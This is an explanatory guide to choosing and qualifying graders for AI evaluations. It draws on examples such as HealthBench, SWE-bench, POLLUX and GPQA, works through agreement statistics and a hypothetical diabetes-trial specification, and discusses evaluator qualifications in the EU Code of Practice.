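# How to specify and qualify the people and models that grade advanced AI evaluations

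## What graders do and what it means for one to be qualified

An evaluation of an AI system is a test. The evaluator (the person or organisation that designs, runs and reports the test) gives the system a set of tasks, collects the outputs and arranges for a grader to score each one. The grader may be a physician reading medical advice, a program running tests on code, or a second AI model comparing an essay with a list of criteria. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and businesses and governments use them to decide which systems to adopt.

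A score of 70 per cent may mean only that a grader accepted 70 per cent of the outputs, whether or not the grader was right to accept them. A grader who misses errors raises the score of every system under test, and one who fails to recognise good but unusual answers lowers it. Anyone who commissions an evaluation therefore has to decide who may grade and what evidence to base that decision on.

### One output, from task to score

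One example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI models. The task in each conversation is to write the best possible response to the user's last message, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The model's response is the output. In one output shown in AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a page from the British government body that tests advanced models, the model explains the reason for insulin treatment, lists the symptoms of low blood sugar and reassures the user about needles.

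Physicians have written a rubric specifically for this conversation. A rubric is a set of written criteria with points or levels attached. One criterion in this rubric, worth 5 points, is "Explains indication for insulin therapy". The grader is GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which decides whether the response meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points and divides by the maximum. For example, a response that meets criteria worth 14 out of 20 points would score 70 per cent. The evaluator reports the average score across all the conversations.

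Some other evaluations give the grader a reference answer, which the evaluator holds to be correct, instead of a list of points. Researchers at the AI Security Institute use written guidance for each question and four possible grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect, and no answer. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, explains that the researchers typically collect five answers to each question and average the grades because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

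The evaluator also chooses what the grader looks at. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

When graders give the same output different grades, an adjudicator, another person with the authority to decide, can settle the grade, or the graders can vote. In Inspect, the AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, a panel of model graders settles a grade only when more than half of them return it. The institute's *Model Grading* specifies that an output without such a majority stays unscored.

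### Who decides what

Producing a score involves several jobs that people often confuse. The task author writes the question, and the rubric author decides what a good answer must contain. The grader applies the rubric to an output, the adjudicator settles disputes, and the evaluator is responsible for the whole evaluation. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria and a model did the grading, so the benchmark should not be described as graded by physicians. Writing criteria and applying them require different abilities. It takes much more medical knowledge to decide that a response about insulin should explain why the patient needs it than to check whether a given response does so.

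SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows what can happen when nobody really acts as the rubric author. Each problem comes from a public software project, where a user reported a fault and a volunteer fixed it. The grader is a program that runs the project's tests, many of which came with the fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the test writers meant to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for judging another solution to the same fault. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* carries the label "Flawed", even though people had validated the set.

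### Programs, people and models

A program is the best grader for anything that can be reduced to an exact condition. It is fast and cheap, and it returns the same grade every time. But it can fail a valid answer that nobody foresaw. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Some of the tests checked for a script at a location the task description never mentioned, so an agent could do everything the description asked and still fail.

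Programs can also be too lenient. Four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better, since they had no chance to revise after feedback as a human developer would. The tests worked properly, but they checked whether the code worked, while the maintainers were deciding whether they wanted it in their projects.

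People can make that second kind of judgement. Anthropic lists human experts as the gold standard for quality and the usual reference for setting up model graders, but also as slow, expensive and hard to find in large numbers. Unlike a program, a person can notice when a rubric fails to test what it was meant to test.

A model grader sits between the two. It is a language model that receives the question, the answer and the criteria and returns a grade. It can read far more free text than a panel of experts could. But its grades can change between identical runs, and it makes its own errors, which an evaluator must test for before relying on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, has guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, which calls for checking any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative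 sample. It also warns that automating can shift an evaluation towards what machines score easily and away from what the evaluator wanted to know.

Evaluators often combine all three. In a coding evaluation, tests may check whether the program works while a model grades the quality of the code. The evaluator must then decide whether an output has to satisfy every grader or only needs a high enough weighted total score.

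### Credentials, tested performance and conduct

Evidence that a grader is qualified comes in three kinds. Credentials are facts about the grader's past, such as a degree, a licence or years in a job. Tested performance is the grader's record on gold items, which are outputs whose correct grade the evaluator has already established. Conduct covers whether the grader has a stake in the result of this particular job, keeps the material confidential and spends the time the work needs. Evaluators may be tempted to substitute credentials for tested performance and conduct, because a CV is by far the easiest to check.

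Credentials do not guarantee good grading. The AI Security Institute typically uses graders with doctorates in the relevant discipline, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that even expert graders introduce inaccuracies and biases. They recommend having several experts grade the same answers. If the grades differ, either the guidance or one of the graders is poor. Their warning draws on their experience as practitioners, and they publish no error rate.

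A grader can also perform well without credentials. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, compared grades from several designs of model grader with expert grades on essays, specialised biology questions and safety tests. Their best design matched, and in some cases beat, a group of non-expert people at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. The human group was a small preliminary pilot, and matching non-experts is a modest standard. But the researchers could measure how closely the model's grades matched the experts' even though the model held no qualification.

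Neither of these ensures that a grader will work conscientiously. To get a human baseline for its questions, the AI Security Institute paid people a base rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some of them typed a short wrong answer and moved on. These people were answering questions, not grading, but graders paid per item face the same temptation, even if they have doctorates. The institute now asks colleagues how they would cheat a payment scheme before using it in a large experiment.

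Independence, which is part of conduct, is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. Developers have an interest in the scores they publish for their own models. But when Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with its own results for models from 2023 to 2025, most agreed closely. Interested parties can therefore report accurate numbers, at least on a test where the answer key leaves them little to judge. The SWE-bench tests don't favor any developer, yet they pass some work that maintainers would refuse. Grading can also lose its independence by accident, because Inspect's standard model-grading functions have the model under evaluation grade its own answers if the evaluator names no grader.

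### Agreement and accuracy

Evaluators rarely know the correct grade for every output, so they often report how closely two graders agree. Agreement is useful evidence about the task and the rubric. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict. If they would not, the score contains noise no matter who grades.

The raw percentage of agreement flatters graders when most outputs deserve the same grade. Suppose that two graders each mark 100 answers as pass or fail:

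| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each of them passes 90 per cent of everything, so two people handing out passes at random at that rate would agree most of the time too. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes that part:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

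Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Both graders would pass an answer by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The table shows why the figure is so much lower than 90 per cent. Of the 15 answers that at least one grader failed, both failed only 5, so the graders mostly disagree about which answers are bad. If the 90 agreements had been 45 passes and 45 fails, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the graders, so a kappa measured on an easy batch does not apply to a hard one.

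Other statistics measure agreement between graders for other kinds of grade. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use Krippendorff's alpha, which suits ordered grades such as incorrect, partially correct and correct, and typically see values between 0.75 and 0.90 on finished question sets.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. Suppose that the 15 answers that at least one grader failed were all bad, and that 15 of the 85 that both passed were bad too. Each grader then caught 10 of the 30 bad answers. Their sensitivity, the share of truly good outputs that a grader passes, is 100 per cent, but their specificity, the share of truly bad outputs that a grader fails, is 33 per cent. Kappa is still 0.44, as it would be if all 85 answers that both passed were good. Graders with the same training can miss the same bad answers, which only gold items reveal, and the more their misses overlap, the better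 their agreement looks.

### When the system knows more than the grader

For a long time, evaluators could assume that a suitable expert would know the subject better than the system under test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, people with doctorates in the field answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted use of the web, answered 34 per cent correctly, where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Searching was a poor substitute for knowing the subject, and a non-expert grading such answers without a key would have been close to useless.

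Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints those human figures beside the scores for Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. The figures appear to be for the full set, since labindex, a third-party index of benchmarks, gives experts 81.3 per cent on Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest model score in Artificial Analysis' own runs, at 96.3 per cent. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the launch results that the commentator Zvi lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* do not include GPQA.

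If an expert graded the model without an answer key, and the two made mistakes independently, then on 100 questions the model would be right and the expert wrong about 18 times, and the reverse would happen about 3 times. An adjudicator who always sided with the expert would decide six out of seven of these disputes wrongly. If the mistakes clustered on the same hard questions, the ratio would favor the model even more.

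The key has its own faults. According to labindex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8 per cent of the Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. A score of 96.3 per cent leaves only about 7 misses, so if the estimate is right, the model matched the key on at least 9 invalid questions. On those questions, its score measures agreement with the key but not accuracy.

Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page, and Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI describes older benchmarks as text-only, easy to grade, quick to complete, and reliant on human experts being better than the models. It suggests that new benchmarks give up one of those properties and accept the extra time and expense. A benchmark that gives up easy grading depends more on its graders. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey,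 three judges mark each piece of work criterion by criterion, and work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication. Some outputs are even harder to grade because no one person can check them unaided.

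## Writing the specification for a grader

A grader specification is a written statement of who may grade an evaluation and under what conditions they will work. The evaluator writes it before recruiting anyone, in this order:

1. State the decision that the score will inform.
2. State the claim that the score has to support.
3. List the judgements a grader must make to support that claim.
4. Name the knowledge that each judgement needs.
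5. Choose the requirements, and the evidence that will show whether a candidate meets them.

It is tempting to begin at step 5, since a recruiter can act on it the same day.

### From the decision to the requirements

A hypothetical company runs trials of diabetes drugs, and an AI system can write its trial analyses. The company has to decide whether a statistician may sign off one of these analyses after reading it, without redoing the calculations. As a test, the system analyses 200 completed trials once each. Each analysis consists of code, results and a three-page report, and graders mark it sound or unsound.

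The decision determines which mistakes are serious. If a grader passes an unsound analysis, the company may come to trust the system and similar errors could reach a regulator, whereas failing a sound one wastes a few hours of a statistician's time.

The company claims that at least 95 per cent of the system's analyses of completed diabetes trials are sound. An analysis is sound if it contains no error that would change the conclusion about whether the drug works or is safe, so a clumsy chart doesn't make it unsound. The claim doesn't cover cancer trials, because the test includes none.

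A claim has to be this precise because the same grades can support very different claims. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases, with a model grader marking each answer against a checklist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4 per cent when every satisfied criterion earned partial credit, but it satisfied every criterion on only 49.6 per cent of the questions. The higher figure supports the claim that the model covers most of what an instructor expects. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the answers without filling in what they leave out.

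With the claim settled, the company can list the judgements behind the word "sound".

| Judgement | Knowledge it needs | Evidence that a grader has it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the analysis addresses the main outcome in the trial's protocol | How trial protocols work | Picks out the main outcome in a practice protocol |
| Whether the method suits the data, including data on patients who dropped out | Statistics of clinical trials | Catches unsuitable methods in gold items |
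| Whether the code produces the results in the report | The programming language R | Finds bugs in gold items |
| Whether the conclusions follow from the results and cover the important side effects | Some knowledge of diabetes treatment | Applies a specialist's note correctly to gold items |

The judgement about dropouts is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a third of the patients on a drug stop taking it because it makes them ill. An analysis of only the patients who finished would make the drug look better than it is, even if the arithmetic were correct. A grader who had never worked on a trial might check the arithmetic and pass the analysis.

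Only the last judgement needs medical knowledge, and a diabetes specialist can supply most of it in a note written before anyone sees an output. The note covers how large an effect matters to patients and which side effects a report must mention. Graders who aren't physicians can then apply the note.

The list also shows how accurate the graders need to be. An analysis is sound only if it passes all four judgements. If a grader gets each judgement on a sound analysis right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of the sound analyses. Even a flawless system would then score below the company's 95 per cent threshold unless somebody corrected the grader's mistakes.

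### What goes wrong with a job title

A company that skipped to step 5 might write something like this:

> Graders must be PhD-level experts in medicine or a related field, with at least five years' experience. They will rate each analysis as sound or unsound. We pay a fixed fee per analysis and expect a fast turnaround.

This specification would admit a molecular biologist who has never dealt with a patient dropping out of a trial, but exclude a statistician with a master's degree who deals with dropouts every week. The recruiter, who probably knows less about trials than anyone else involved, has to decide what counts as a related field. Graders have to guess what "sound" means, so one may fail an analysis for a missing caveat while another passes it. Because the fee is fixed, graders who read the least earn the most for their time. Nobody has the authority to settle disagreements between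 graders.

A doctorate in the relevant discipline, which the AI Security Institute's graders typically have, can still be a sensible requirement. But somebody has to use steps 3 and 4 to work out which discipline that is.

Reputation has similar limits. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes how the company chooses experts to evaluate AI answers on politics and breaking news. Part of its method starts from the judgements the experts need to make. For a story about a disputed military strike, the company would want a former policymaker to assess official signals, an investigative journalist to recognise first-hand reporting, and an academic to supply the history.

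Forum AI also wants people with public reputations, arguing that they have more to lose by changing a grade under pressure. This is a reasonable argument about independence, but a well-known commentator may already have published a view on the question, and would then have a reputation to protect by failing answers that contradict it. Forum AI also claims that its experts reason better than current AI systems about complex political issues, but it describes no test of the experts and has a commercial interest in the claim.

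### A different panel for each criterion

Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues matched graders to judgements on a much larger scale in *Eye of Judgement* (2025). They built POLLUX, a test of how well language models write in Russian. Its 2,100 prompts cover 35 types of task, from poetry to computer code, and seven models produced 11,500 answers to them.

POLLUX has 66 criteria, and on average about 16 apply to an answer. Most are scored 0, 1 or 2. Martynov and colleagues sent each criterion to a panel with the knowledge to judge it, rather than giving a whole answer to one expert. They used ten expert panels and one they call the crowd. The crowd judged whether an answer repeated itself excessively. Editors judged literacy, the literature panel judged metre and rhyme, and translators judged whether a translation kept the tone of the original. If several panels could have judged a criterion,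 the researchers chose one based on the style of the prompt, so a scientific text went to the science panel.

The researchers selected, trained and tested the experts. Before grading began, they also showed the experts samples of machine-written text, so that the experts would recognise its typical features. The experts had to give a written reason for each grade, and the researchers discarded grades whose reasons did not follow the required format.

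The number of graders varied too. Five people judged each of the critical criteria, which cover major failures such as an answer in the wrong language. Most of the criteria that needed an expert had only two graders, because the panels were too small for more. One grader's mistake could therefore affect these judgements more, even though they required the most knowledge.

In about 15,300 cases, roughly a tenth of the final grades, there were only two graders and they disagreed. POLLUX has no adjudicator for such disputes and averages the grades, so a 0 and a 2 become a 1 that neither expert chose. Martynov and colleagues removed these cases and found that the ranking of the models stayed the same. This supports using the grades to choose between models, but it gives less assurance about the grade of any particular answer.

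The shortage was worst for technical work. The experts for question answering, code and science problems were available only briefly, so 800 of the prompts went to three models instead of seven. The paper also lists two graders for each technical criterion, but according to a note elsewhere, the technical tasks had no second grader because there were too few specialists. Several technical criteria have a perfect agreement score of 1.0, the same score that comparing one grader's ratings with themselves would produce.

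Elsewhere, agreement depended heavily on the criterion. It was 0.90 for both metre and rhyme, since specialists can agree on whether a line scans, but 0.71 for the general impression of an answer, even though the researchers had assigned five graders to judge it. Adding graders makes the average more stable but doesn't give them a common standard.

This work took 24,447 hours and cost about $262,000 at $10.73 an hour. That is just over two hours and $23 per answer. The same hours at a senior statistician's rate would cost many times more. Splitting the criteria is worthwhile when no single person could judge them all, as with Russian verse and computer code. In the diabetes example, one trial statistician with the specialist's note can make all four judgements, so the company doesn't need separate panels.

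### Who should write the criteria

The specialist's note raises the question of who should write criteria in general. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by domain experts, lay users and language models. The researchers, from the University of Notre Dame and Microsoft, used five models and recruited five registered dietitians, five licensed maths teachers, and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three tasks in their own field, and each model wrote criteria for the tasks in both fields. Everyone wrote criteria first from the prompt alone, and again after reading three AI-written answers.

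The dietitians tended to write thresholds. For a question about breakfast cereals, one required less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10 per cent for both fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. One model wrote a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar, which leaves the grader to decide how much sugar is too much.

Each group also missed some criteria. The lay users wrote none about whether a diet was safe, while the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. The experts in both fields wrote nothing about layout until they had seen some answers, whereas the lay users had included it from the start.

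Reading the answers first harmed the models' criteria most, which then mostly described what the answers already contained. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a criterion to exclude them, but the models added no such criterion. Some of the models' criteria contradicted the experts'. One maths teacher required a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while a model's criterion also required a breakdown of the next steps. A grader who followed the model's criterion would reward an answer that the teacher would fail.

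Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, and check later for omissions if the budget allows. Lay users can contribute criteria while they try out the system. Models can write basic checks that an answer covers the prompt, and can help people turn vague preferences into statements a grader can apply.

This is sensible advice, but the study involved only 20 people, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's criteria led to more accurate grades. They also gave the models minimal instructions and collected the models' criteria in August 2024. Current models with better instructions might write much less generic criteria. The reason for having experts write their criteria before they see the outputs is less likely to go out of date, since the outputs influenced the people's criteria as well.

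Experts who are good at writing criteria aren't necessarily willing to apply them. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The three developers drafted criteria from online guides and found them too generic. "We are not experts in this domain", one said. They then paid teaching experts to revise the criteria in three 90-minute workshops.

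The workshops produced more descriptive criteria. The experts also noticed that they often disagreed with a model grader applying the criteria, and they tried to fix this by rewording the criteria. They made only small edits because they couldn't immediately see how a new wording changed the model's scores.

The team then had the experts grade the chatbot's conversations. They had to read each one in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This soon proved too tedious, and the developers took over the grading, although they had built the chatbot and admitted they lacked the knowledge. The project had found suitable experts, but its plan required more of their time than they were willing to give.

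For the diabetes trials, the specialist and a senior trial statistician should write the criteria before seeing any of the 200 analyses. The statisticians who will have to read such reports can comment afterwards on how clear the reports are, but their comments should not affect whether an analysis counts as sound. The graders should be people who have agreed to spend several days on the work.

### How some published evaluations chose their graders

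| Evaluation or evaluator | Stated requirement | Number recruited | Test or other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLLUX | A place on the panel responsible for the criterion | Ten expert panels and a crowd panel | Examination before grading; agreement scores for the criteria |
| Business-school cases (Patel and colleagues) | Training as an annotator | Three | Annotators graded before seeing the model grader's rubric or scores |
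| METR's review of AI-written code | Maintaining the software project in question | Four | Adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions |
| Forum AI | Public reputation, dispassionate reasoning, a mix of professions | Not stated | None described |

METR's requirement follows most directly from its claim. It wanted to know whether maintainers would accept the code, so it needed people who make that decision, whatever their degrees, rather than a professor of computer science.

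The three annotators in the business-school study had the narrower job of checking whether the automated grades agreed with human judgement. The cases cover 18 disciplines, and three people are unlikely to include a specialist in each. Their agreement with the model grader is therefore better evidence that the grader applies a checklist sensibly than that it recognises good work in a field such as finance.

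### The fields of a complete specification

After domain knowledge, the specification needs a separate field for skill in evaluation, because an excellent statistician may still ignore a rubric or become stricter as the day goes on. None of the ten experts who wrote criteria for the Notre Dame and Microsoft researchers had written them for a language model before. A grader's language and knowledge of local practice can matter as much as their knowledge of the subject. For example, what counts as good maths teaching depends partly on the standards of the school or state, and a trial analysis has to satisfy particular regulators.

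The independence requirement excludes the system's developers from grading, but other people also have a stake in the result. For example, a company statistician whose job the system might replace has a reason to fail its work. The confidentiality requirement protects both the patients' data and the test, since a developer who obtained the analyses and their grades could train a system on them.

Graders need enough time per item to make the judgements on the list, and they should not earn less for using it. If two graders score each item, the evaluation needs an adjudicator in case they deadlock, but three can settle a simple pass or fail by vote. The adjudicator should know at least as much as the graders and should see their reasons. The evaluator should write down the grounds for removing a grader before the work starts. Otherwise it could later drop the graders whose results it disliked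 and call it quality control.

A good specification for the diabetes trials might read as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | The company will let statisticians sign off the system's analyses without redoing the calculations if at least 95 per cent are sound. Sound means free of errors that would change the conclusion about whether the drug works or is safe. |
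| Domain knowledge | Has analysed at least three clinical trials, including one with many dropouts, and can read R. No particular degree. |
| Skill in evaluation | Grades 20 gold items before starting and gets at least 16 right, with a written reason for each grade. |
| Language and local practice | Reads technical English fluently. Knows what American and European regulators expect of a trial analysis. |
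| Independence | Took no part in building, selling or choosing the system. Does not work for the company or the developer. |
| Security and confidentiality | Signs a confidentiality agreement, works only on the company's computers and puts no material into outside AI tools. |
| Time per item | About 45 minutes, with hourly pay and no bonus for speed. |
| Graders per item | Two, who work separately. |
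| Adjudicator | A senior trial statistician from outside the company, who reads both graders' reasons without their names. |
| Grounds for removal | Gets fewer than 16 of another 20 gold items right during the work, hides a conflict of interest or breaks the confidentiality agreement. |

The master's-level statistician can now apply, and the molecular biologist would have to show some experience of trials. Writing the fields out also shows how much time grading will take. If two graders each spend 45 minutes on each of the 200 analyses, they need 300 hours in total, or 30 hours per person in a pool of ten. Each grader also needs 30 hours for the 40 gold items, which brings the total to 600 hours, excluding the adjudicator's time.

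## Setting requirements strict enough to mean something and loose enough to fill

The diabetes company needs about ten graders who can each spare 60 hours. It could easily write requirements that almost nobody meets, or ones so loose that anybody could claim to meet them.

### Two ways to get the wording wrong

If the company asks only for "suitably qualified experts", the molecular biologist with no trial experience can apply again, and the recruiter has no clear grounds for turning her down. A manager who wants the system approved could also appoint a lenient former colleague, and nobody could show that the appointment broke a rule.

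Now suppose the company asks for a doctorate in biostatistics, ten years of work on diabetes trials and a published paper on testing AI. These requirements exclude most of the people who could do the job. If nobody qualified applies, the company has to postpone the evaluation, grade the analyses itself or quietly drop a requirement. If it drops one, it will probably choose the one its preferred candidate doesn't meet.

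A good requirement is usually both precise and broad, as is a good criterion in a rubric. "Has analysed at least three clinical trials" is precise, and thousands of people meet it. "An internationally recognised authority on clinical trials" is both vague and narrow, because nobody can say exactly who qualifies and few people could claim the title.

### When to settle the meaning in advance

Somebody eventually has to decide what a vague requirement means. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when that decision is made. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone drives. With a standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, a court decides afterwards how fast was too fast. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody has to apply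 it or figure out how to comply with it. Rules are therefore worth the effort when similar cases come up often. If cases are rare and varied, lawmakers would waste effort on situations that never arise.

The company can make the same comparison, here with invented numbers. Suppose a precise requirement takes 40 hours to write and ten minutes to apply to each candidate, while "suitably qualified" takes 5 hours to agree on and two hours of argument per candidate. The precise version takes 35 more hours at the start but saves about 1.8 hours per candidate, so it saves time overall from the twentieth candidate onward.

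Candidates save time too, because they can tell whether to apply. Knowing the requirements in advance matters even more for organisations that evaluate AI systems for a living, because they have to hire and train people long before a contract appears. They can't do that sensibly if they only learn what "qualified" means when somebody rejects them.

Kaplow also distinguished precision from simplicity. A precise rule can include exceptions and alternatives, such as "a doctorate, or three completed trials". When people complain that rules exclude good people, the problem is often that the rules are too simple.

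Besides these costs, an evaluation has to account for conflicts of interest. A court that decides whether a driver went too fast normally has no stake in the answer, whereas the company may want the system to pass. If the company also decides who counts as suitably qualified, it can influence the score through its choice of graders. That is a reason to write precise requirements even for an evaluation that will run only once, or to have someone without a stake interpret the vague ones.

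### How quickly a pool empties

The specification for the diabetes trials requires no particular degree. Suppose the company's lawyers find this too lax and add some requirements that each sound reasonable. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the requirements are independent, so meeting one doesn't change a person's chance of meeting another.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
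|---|---|---|
| Biostatistician | | 5,000 |
| Has a doctorate | 50% | 2,500 |
| Has experience of clinical trials | 40% | 1,000 |
| Has built AI evaluations | 2% | 20 |
| Has no financial ties to the company or the developer | 60% | 12 |
| Is free this month | 25% | 3 |

The eligible pool, meaning everyone who meets all the requirements and can do the work in time, has shrunk from 5,000 people to three on average. With these shares, there is about a 5 per cent chance that nobody qualifies and a 42 per cent chance that fewer than three people do.

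Even if all three accept, they may not have enough time. Grading each of the 200 analyses twice takes 300 hours, so each person would have to grade for 100 hours and spend another 30 on gold items. Those 130 hours are more than three weeks of full-time work, and someone with 60 free hours this month may not be able to commit to that.

If a share *s* of people meet a requirement, removing it multiplies the pool by 1/*s*. Without the doctorate requirement the pool would double to 6, and without the deadline it would rise to 12. Allowing financial ties would add only two people, and the evaluation would no longer be independent. Removing the requirement for experience building AI evaluations would have a far larger effect than any of these, multiplying the pool by 50.

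The company may still have a good reason to want that experience, since somebody has to train the graders and notice when they start interpreting the rubric differently. But one person can do this for the whole panel. If the company requires evaluation experience from only one person per panel, 150 people remain.

The company still has to find that one person. Only about three of the 150 will have built AI evaluations, and ten graders picked at random would include at least one of them only 18 per cent of the time. Looking outside biostatistics is easier, because someone who trains the graders but doesn't grade doesn't need to know how to handle dropouts.

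### What correlation changes

Real requirements are rarely independent. In the example, 100 of the 5,000 biostatisticians have built AI evaluations, and the calculation gives them the same chance as everybody else of meeting the other requirements. If most of them worked in university hospitals, so that 80 per cent had doctorates and 60 per cent of those had trial experience, the final pool would be about seven instead of three.

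Financial ties could easily have the opposite effect. AI developers pay for a lot of evaluation work, so people experienced in it may be unusually likely to have been paid by them. If only 10 per cent of the experienced people had no ties, instead of 60 per cent, the pool would contain half a person on average. The two requirements would then be nearly incompatible, although each looks lenient in the table.

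You can therefore infer very little about the size of the pool from the five percentages alone. It could be as large as 100, if everyone who had built evaluations also met all the other requirements, or as small as zero.

Correlation between requirements also changes how much the company gains by relaxing one. If 90 per cent of the people who met the other requirements had doctorates, dropping the doctorate would enlarge the pool by only a ninth. But keeping it would also add little to the screening, since it would exclude only a tenth of those people.

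Counting qualified people is safer than estimating their number by multiplying percentages. The company could start with the rarest requirement, list by name the people who meet it, and check them against the other requirements. Checking a hundred names takes a few days. If too few people qualify, the company finds out before it publishes the requirements.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union faced this trade-off when it wrote rules for testing the most advanced AI models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

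*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a provider, the company that offers a model, should test it for systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Every provider the chapter covers has to consider four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The requirements apply to evaluators, so they cover more than grading.

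Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that conduct the evaluations. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. The appendix then lists three "indicative qualifications":

1. A doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk.
2. Having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used.
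3. Three years of work in a directly relevant field. If the field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it, or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge, also counts.

Any one of the listed qualifications is enough, and because the list is indicative, others may be too. For example, a security engineer without a degree who has spent three years testing company networks for weaknesses would meet the third qualification for cyberattacks. The allowance for nascent fields matters most for loss of control, where requiring three years in the job would exclude many capable people. The team as a whole must combine both kinds of knowledge, so a biologist can supply one and a software engineer the other.

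Appendix 3.5 covers independent external evaluators, whom a provider normally has to involve as well as its own team. To be "adequately qualified", they must meet three conditions:

1. They have significant expertise in the risk, and are technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations.
2. They have appropriate information security protocols.
3. They have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to it.

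This list makes no allowance for equivalent qualifications or nascent fields. Its first condition requires knowledge of the risk, technical skill and evaluation experience together, the combination that left the company with no candidates. Appendix 3.5 is unclear on whether two organisations could meet this condition jointly, whereas the requirements in Appendix 3.4 clearly apply to the team as a whole. Appendix 3.5 also leaves "significant" undefined, so a provider could read it as two years of experience or as fifteen.

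### Does the exemption reward a narrow reading?

A provider can go without external evaluators in two cases. In the first, its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that already meets the chapter's conditions for a safe reference. In the second, the provider fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The chapter's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

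The second exemption is understandable, because a rule nobody can satisfy would block the release of even a safe model. But the provider writes the call and judges the applicants, so it decides whether anyone is qualified and benefits if nobody is.

How strictly a provider interprets "qualified" can greatly affect its chance of finding an evaluator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 organisations could test a model for a particular risk, and that each independently has a 30 per cent chance of being free in time. If the provider considers six of them qualified, the chance that none is free is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. If it considers only one qualified, the chance is 70 per cent, even if its search is just as genuine.

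A provider avoids substantial obligations if its search for external evaluators fails. If the search succeeds, the provider must give them adequate access to the model, computing power, engineering support and time. The chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The provider also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, and the evaluators might find something that delays the release.

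The provider's discretion is limited. It reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules, and must justify its use of the exemption to that office. The chapter's recitals also call for reading every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A reading that guarantees an empty pool would be hard to defend on that basis.

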